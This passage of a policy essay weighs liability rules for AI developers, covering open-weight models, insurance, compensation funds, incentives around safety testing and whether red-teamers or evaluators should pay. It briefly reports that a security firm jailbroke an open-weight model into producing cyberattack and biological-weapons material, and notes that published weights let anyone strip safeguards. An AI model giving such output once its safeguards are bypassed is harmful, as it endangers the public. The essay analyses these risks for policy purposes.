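Opponents of new liability rules worry mainly about lost innovation. Reason magazine argued that two of Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind China. The sponsors' answer, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, is that the bill doesn't stop companies from innovating and only makes them accountable for their choices.

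Either side can be right, depending on who benefits from the product. Suppose the developer in the worked example expects a profit of $5 million before it pays for testing or liability. Under strict liability those costs come to $6 million, so it won't release the model. If nobody else gains from the model, that is the right result, because the release would cost more than it was worth. Under negligence the developer would release it anyway, because it would pay only $4 million and the victims would bear the other $2 million.

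Now suppose the model would also give its users $20 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for. Strict liability would still stop the release, even though it would be well worth having. This objection to strict liability is serious for a free tutoring app or a medical tool for poor countries, but much weaker for a chatbot whose owner collects most of the benefit through subscriptions.

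The argument about China is weaker. At the hearing, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. American liability law can also apply to foreign companies that do business in the United States, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a legal representative there to receive lawsuits. American developers might still be at a disadvantage in other markets, though American carmakers and drugmakers already sell abroad under demanding liability rules at home.

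Developers have less control over open-weight models than over models they run themselves, which they can monitor for misuse, fit with stronger filters and withdraw. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer earns nothing from most of the copies. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. A university that released a useful model might face claims over thousands of products it had never heard of.

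According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they said strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the opposite effect is more likely. The British security company Mindgard has jailbroken Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to produce dangerous material on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

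A developer that cannot recall a model after release should take more care before releasing it, and that inability should not excuse it from liability. Its liability should depend on what it could have foreseen at release. If tests showed that an inexpensive modification would enable the model to give competent instructions for making weapons, the developer should answer for releasing it. Responsibility should fall on a stranger who later trained the model on private data and turned it into a manipulative companion. The AI LEAD Act's rule on substantial modification takes a similar approach, although courts would have to decide which changes were substantial.

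Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for every mistake in a companion app may prefer to run the app itself, because it would then control the system prompt. The app might be safer, but small companies would lose access to the model and users would have fewer options.

### Liability alongside regulation

Some people who dislike regulation prefer lawsuits. In a draft statute, the policy writer Dean Ball criticises state rules on how developers design, train and test models, especially for burdening startups and open-source communities. The draft would preserve states' general laws, including the common law under which people sue for negligence. On this view, courts can deal with harm when it happens, and legislators needn't guess which precautions will work.

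The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. The worked example supports his objection. A developer with $20 million does no testing under either liability rule, because bankruptcy protects it from most of the loss. A law requiring $4 million of testing before release would change its behaviour, if enforced.

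### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with a developer that can't pay. If the developer had to insure itself for $100 million before releasing the model, victims could collect in full, and the insurer would want to know how well the developer had tested the model. The insurer might charge the expected loss plus 20% for its own costs.

| Spent on testing | Insurance premium | Developer's total cost |
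|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12m | $12m |
| $2m | $6m | $8m |
| $4m | $2.4m | $6.4m |
| $9m | $1.2m | $10.2m |

The developer now chooses to spend $4 million on testing even if it has few assets of its own. But this works only if the insurer can judge the testing. If every developer pays the same premium, the cheapest choice is again to test nothing. An insurer would therefore need access to red-team results or a reliable outside evaluation.

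Insurers would also struggle because one model can fail in many products at once. If a thousand apps each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year, losses average $10 million a year whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, actual losses will usually be close to that figure. If all the apps run on one model and share its flaw, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion in one year. It would have to charge more or exclude such flaws from the policy.

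The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, offers a partial model. It requires the owners of American nuclear reactors to carry private insurance, and all of them to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. Developers of the most capable models could share very large losses in the same way, which would give each a financial reason to complain about a careless competitor.

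A compensation fund could help people whom a negligence rule leaves uncompensated. Since the late 1980s, an American fund financed by a small tax on each vaccine dose has paid people who suffer certain injuries after vaccination. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In the worked example, negligence leads the developer to do $4 million of testing but leaves victims with $2 million of expected loss. A $2 million levy on the release could cover that loss. The developer would then pay $6 million in total, as under strict liability, and would still have a reason to test because it would remain liable for negligence.

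The difficulty is deciding who qualifies. The vaccine programme lists injuries and the periods within which they must appear, and usually presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that fits. No one has a comparable list for chatbot conversations. A fund could begin with clearer cases, such as a user who followed a chatbot's instructions to take a dangerous dose of medicine. Paying for every suicide by someone who had used a chatbot would cover many deaths that no chatbot had caused, but if the fund required proof of causation, grieving families would face many of the problems they already face in court.

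### Does liability discourage looking?

Plaintiffs can use test records as evidence, so a developer may be tempted not to create any. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain*, "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour, though they accept that frequent warnings could help a company argue that it acted responsibly.

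Testing for flaws can cost a developer more than not testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $100 million loss, and plaintiffs would have a 40% chance of proving negligence if the developer had done no testing. The developer's expected damages are then 10% × 40% × $100 million, or $4 million. Spending $2 million on testing cuts the chance of the loss to 5%, but the test records raise the plaintiffs' chance of winning to 90%. The developer now expects to pay $6.5 million, made up of $4.5 million in damages and $2 million for testing. It saves $2.5 million by not testing, although testing would have reduced the expected harm by $5 million.

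Courts could correct this by treating a failure to test as strong evidence of negligence. If plaintiffs had the same 90% chance of winning against a company that hadn't tested, not testing would cost the company $9 million, and testing would be cheaper. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal duty to test and publish the results, which would also make a failure to test harder to defend.

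There is little direct evidence that AI developers avoid tests for fear of lawsuits, and VandeHei and Allen's expectation about lawyers is only a prediction. OpenAI added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health two months after the Raine family sued. The lawsuit may not have prompted the new benchmarks, but it clearly didn't stop the company from testing. It is easier to imagine staff running the tests but reporting a dangerous finding by telephone instead of in writing, so that engineers who joined the team later would never hear of it.

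Strict liability removes part of the incentive not to test, because a plaintiff no longer has to prove what the company knew. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $10 million in damages. Testing costs $2 million but lowers expected damages to $5 million, for a total of $7 million. Punitive damages can restore that incentive. If records of an imperfectly repaired flaw doubled every award, a developer that tested would expect to pay $2 million plus 5% × $200 million, or $12 million, so not testing would again be cheaper. Test records can also still help a plaintiff show that a product was defective.

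Another solution would be to keep test records out of court. A 2005 federal law gives American hospitals some protection of this kind. The analyses of medical errors that they prepare for specialist safety organisations are generally confidential, and plaintiffs usually can't use them. The law doesn't protect the patient's own medical record, so a hospital can't hide what happened by sending a copy to a safety organisation.

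Broad protection for AI developers would be a mistake, because both injured families and careful developers need these records in court.

A narrower rule could protect engineers' candid analysis of why a safeguard failed, while still letting the court see test results, conversation logs and release decisions. It could also require the developer, as a condition of protection, to give the results to a regulator promptly and begin a repair. A tester could then write "I think our training caused this" without the plaintiff using it in court, but the developer could not conceal that 12 of 40 conversations had gone wrong.

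### Should red-teamers and evaluators ever pay?

A developer might want an evaluator that missed a flaw to pay part of the damages. Financial auditors have faced similar demands for about a century. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender sued accountants who had certified the accounts of a company that turned out to be insolvent. Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, refused to make them liable to the lender for carelessness alone, because they might then face claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable for fraud.

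Two years later Congress made auditors liable to investors for false accounts that they certify in a public share offering. An auditor therefore answers for a formal opinion on which it expects investors to rely, unless it can prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts.

Most AI testers are in a weaker position than an auditor.

| Who tests | Control over release | Access | Fee | Independence |
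|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red-teamer | Can advise | Usually extensive | A salary | Low, since the developer is the employer |
| Red-teamer under contract | Can advise | What the developer provides | Usually tiny compared with the possible loss | Limited, especially if they want more work |
| Embedded evaluator | Can advise and publish | Broader, within agreed limits | Sometimes none | Greater, but the developer can end the arrangement |
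| Auditor of a listed company | Can refuse an opinion that the company needs by law | Whatever it needs to support the opinion | Can include the cost of liability | Protected by rules, though the client pays |

The most important difference between developers, internal red teams and external researchers is how much control they have. It would be unfair to hold red-teamers responsible for a release they couldn't stop, or evaluators for a flaw in a system the developer never showed them.

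An evaluator's fee limits how much liability it can accept. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 to assess the model in the worked example, and the developer does the full $4 million of testing. If the evaluator had to pay 10% of a $100 million loss that had a 2% chance of happening, its expected liability would be $200,000, its entire fee. It would have to charge about twice as much, refuse the work or write a report too cautious to be useful. Nonprofit evaluators that take no payment would have the most reason to leave. The work would pass to large firms that can afford insurance and want to keep the developer as a client.

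Liability can also weaken an evaluator's independence after harm occurs. An evaluator that might have to pay part of the damages has the same interest as the developer in denying that the flaw existed or caused the harm. Without that risk, it could tell the court frankly what it found and what the developer refused to show it.

Liability does not guarantee careful auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen could be sued over its audits, but it still approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. An AI evaluator that also sold consulting services to the developer would have a similar reason to overlook problems.

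An evaluator should still be liable if it gives a careless or dishonest assurance on which it expects the public to rely, as the *Good Housekeeping* case suggests, or if it certifies tests that the developer never ran. Capping liability at some multiple of the evaluator's fee would keep careful evaluators in business, but the cap should not protect an evaluator that lied.

Auditors whose work is required by law come closest to deserving an auditor's liability. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would require third-party audits of large developers nationwide. These auditors can demand to see more than a volunteer can, and can include the cost of insurance in their fees. They should still answer only for the opinion they sign, not for dangers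 the developer's safety plan left out.

Individual red-teamers should almost never pay for harm a model causes. If an employee carelessly misses a flaw, the employer should pay, since it hired the employee, set the deadline and decided when to release the model. A freelancer's contract should require the developer to cover claims from users. The exception is deliberate wrongdoing, such as faking test results or selling a jailbreak to criminals.

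### Blame and payment

The party that pays for a harm doesn't have to be the party morally to blame for it. Under strict liability, a developer that took every reasonable precaution could owe $100 million without deserving any blame. The payment would only shift the cost of the harm from the victim to the developer, which chose to take the risk.

People can also deserve blame when nobody owes any money. Two managers at different companies might cancel the same test of long conversations to meet a launch date. One company's model then injures a user, while the other company happens to replace its model before it harms anyone. The first company may owe a large sum and the second owes nothing, but the managers deserve the same criticism because they made the same decision.

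Criminal punishment should depend more heavily on blame than compensation does. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison if their companies' agents cause damage through hacking. As 葉 describes the bill, a developer could be criminally liable if it merely should have known that its agent could hack. That is a reasonable basis for making a company compensate a victim, but a weak one for imprisoning someone. Prison makes more sense for an executive who knew about a serious danger and hid it.

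A promise can create moral responsibility without giving victims any right to payment. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, which President Trump called "morally binding". People can fairly criticise a company that breaks the commitment, but the family of the companion app's user would still need a law or a contract to get compensation.

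Insurance most clearly separates payment from blame. Even if an insurer paid the companion-app user's family in full, the developer would still owe them an explanation and a repair.
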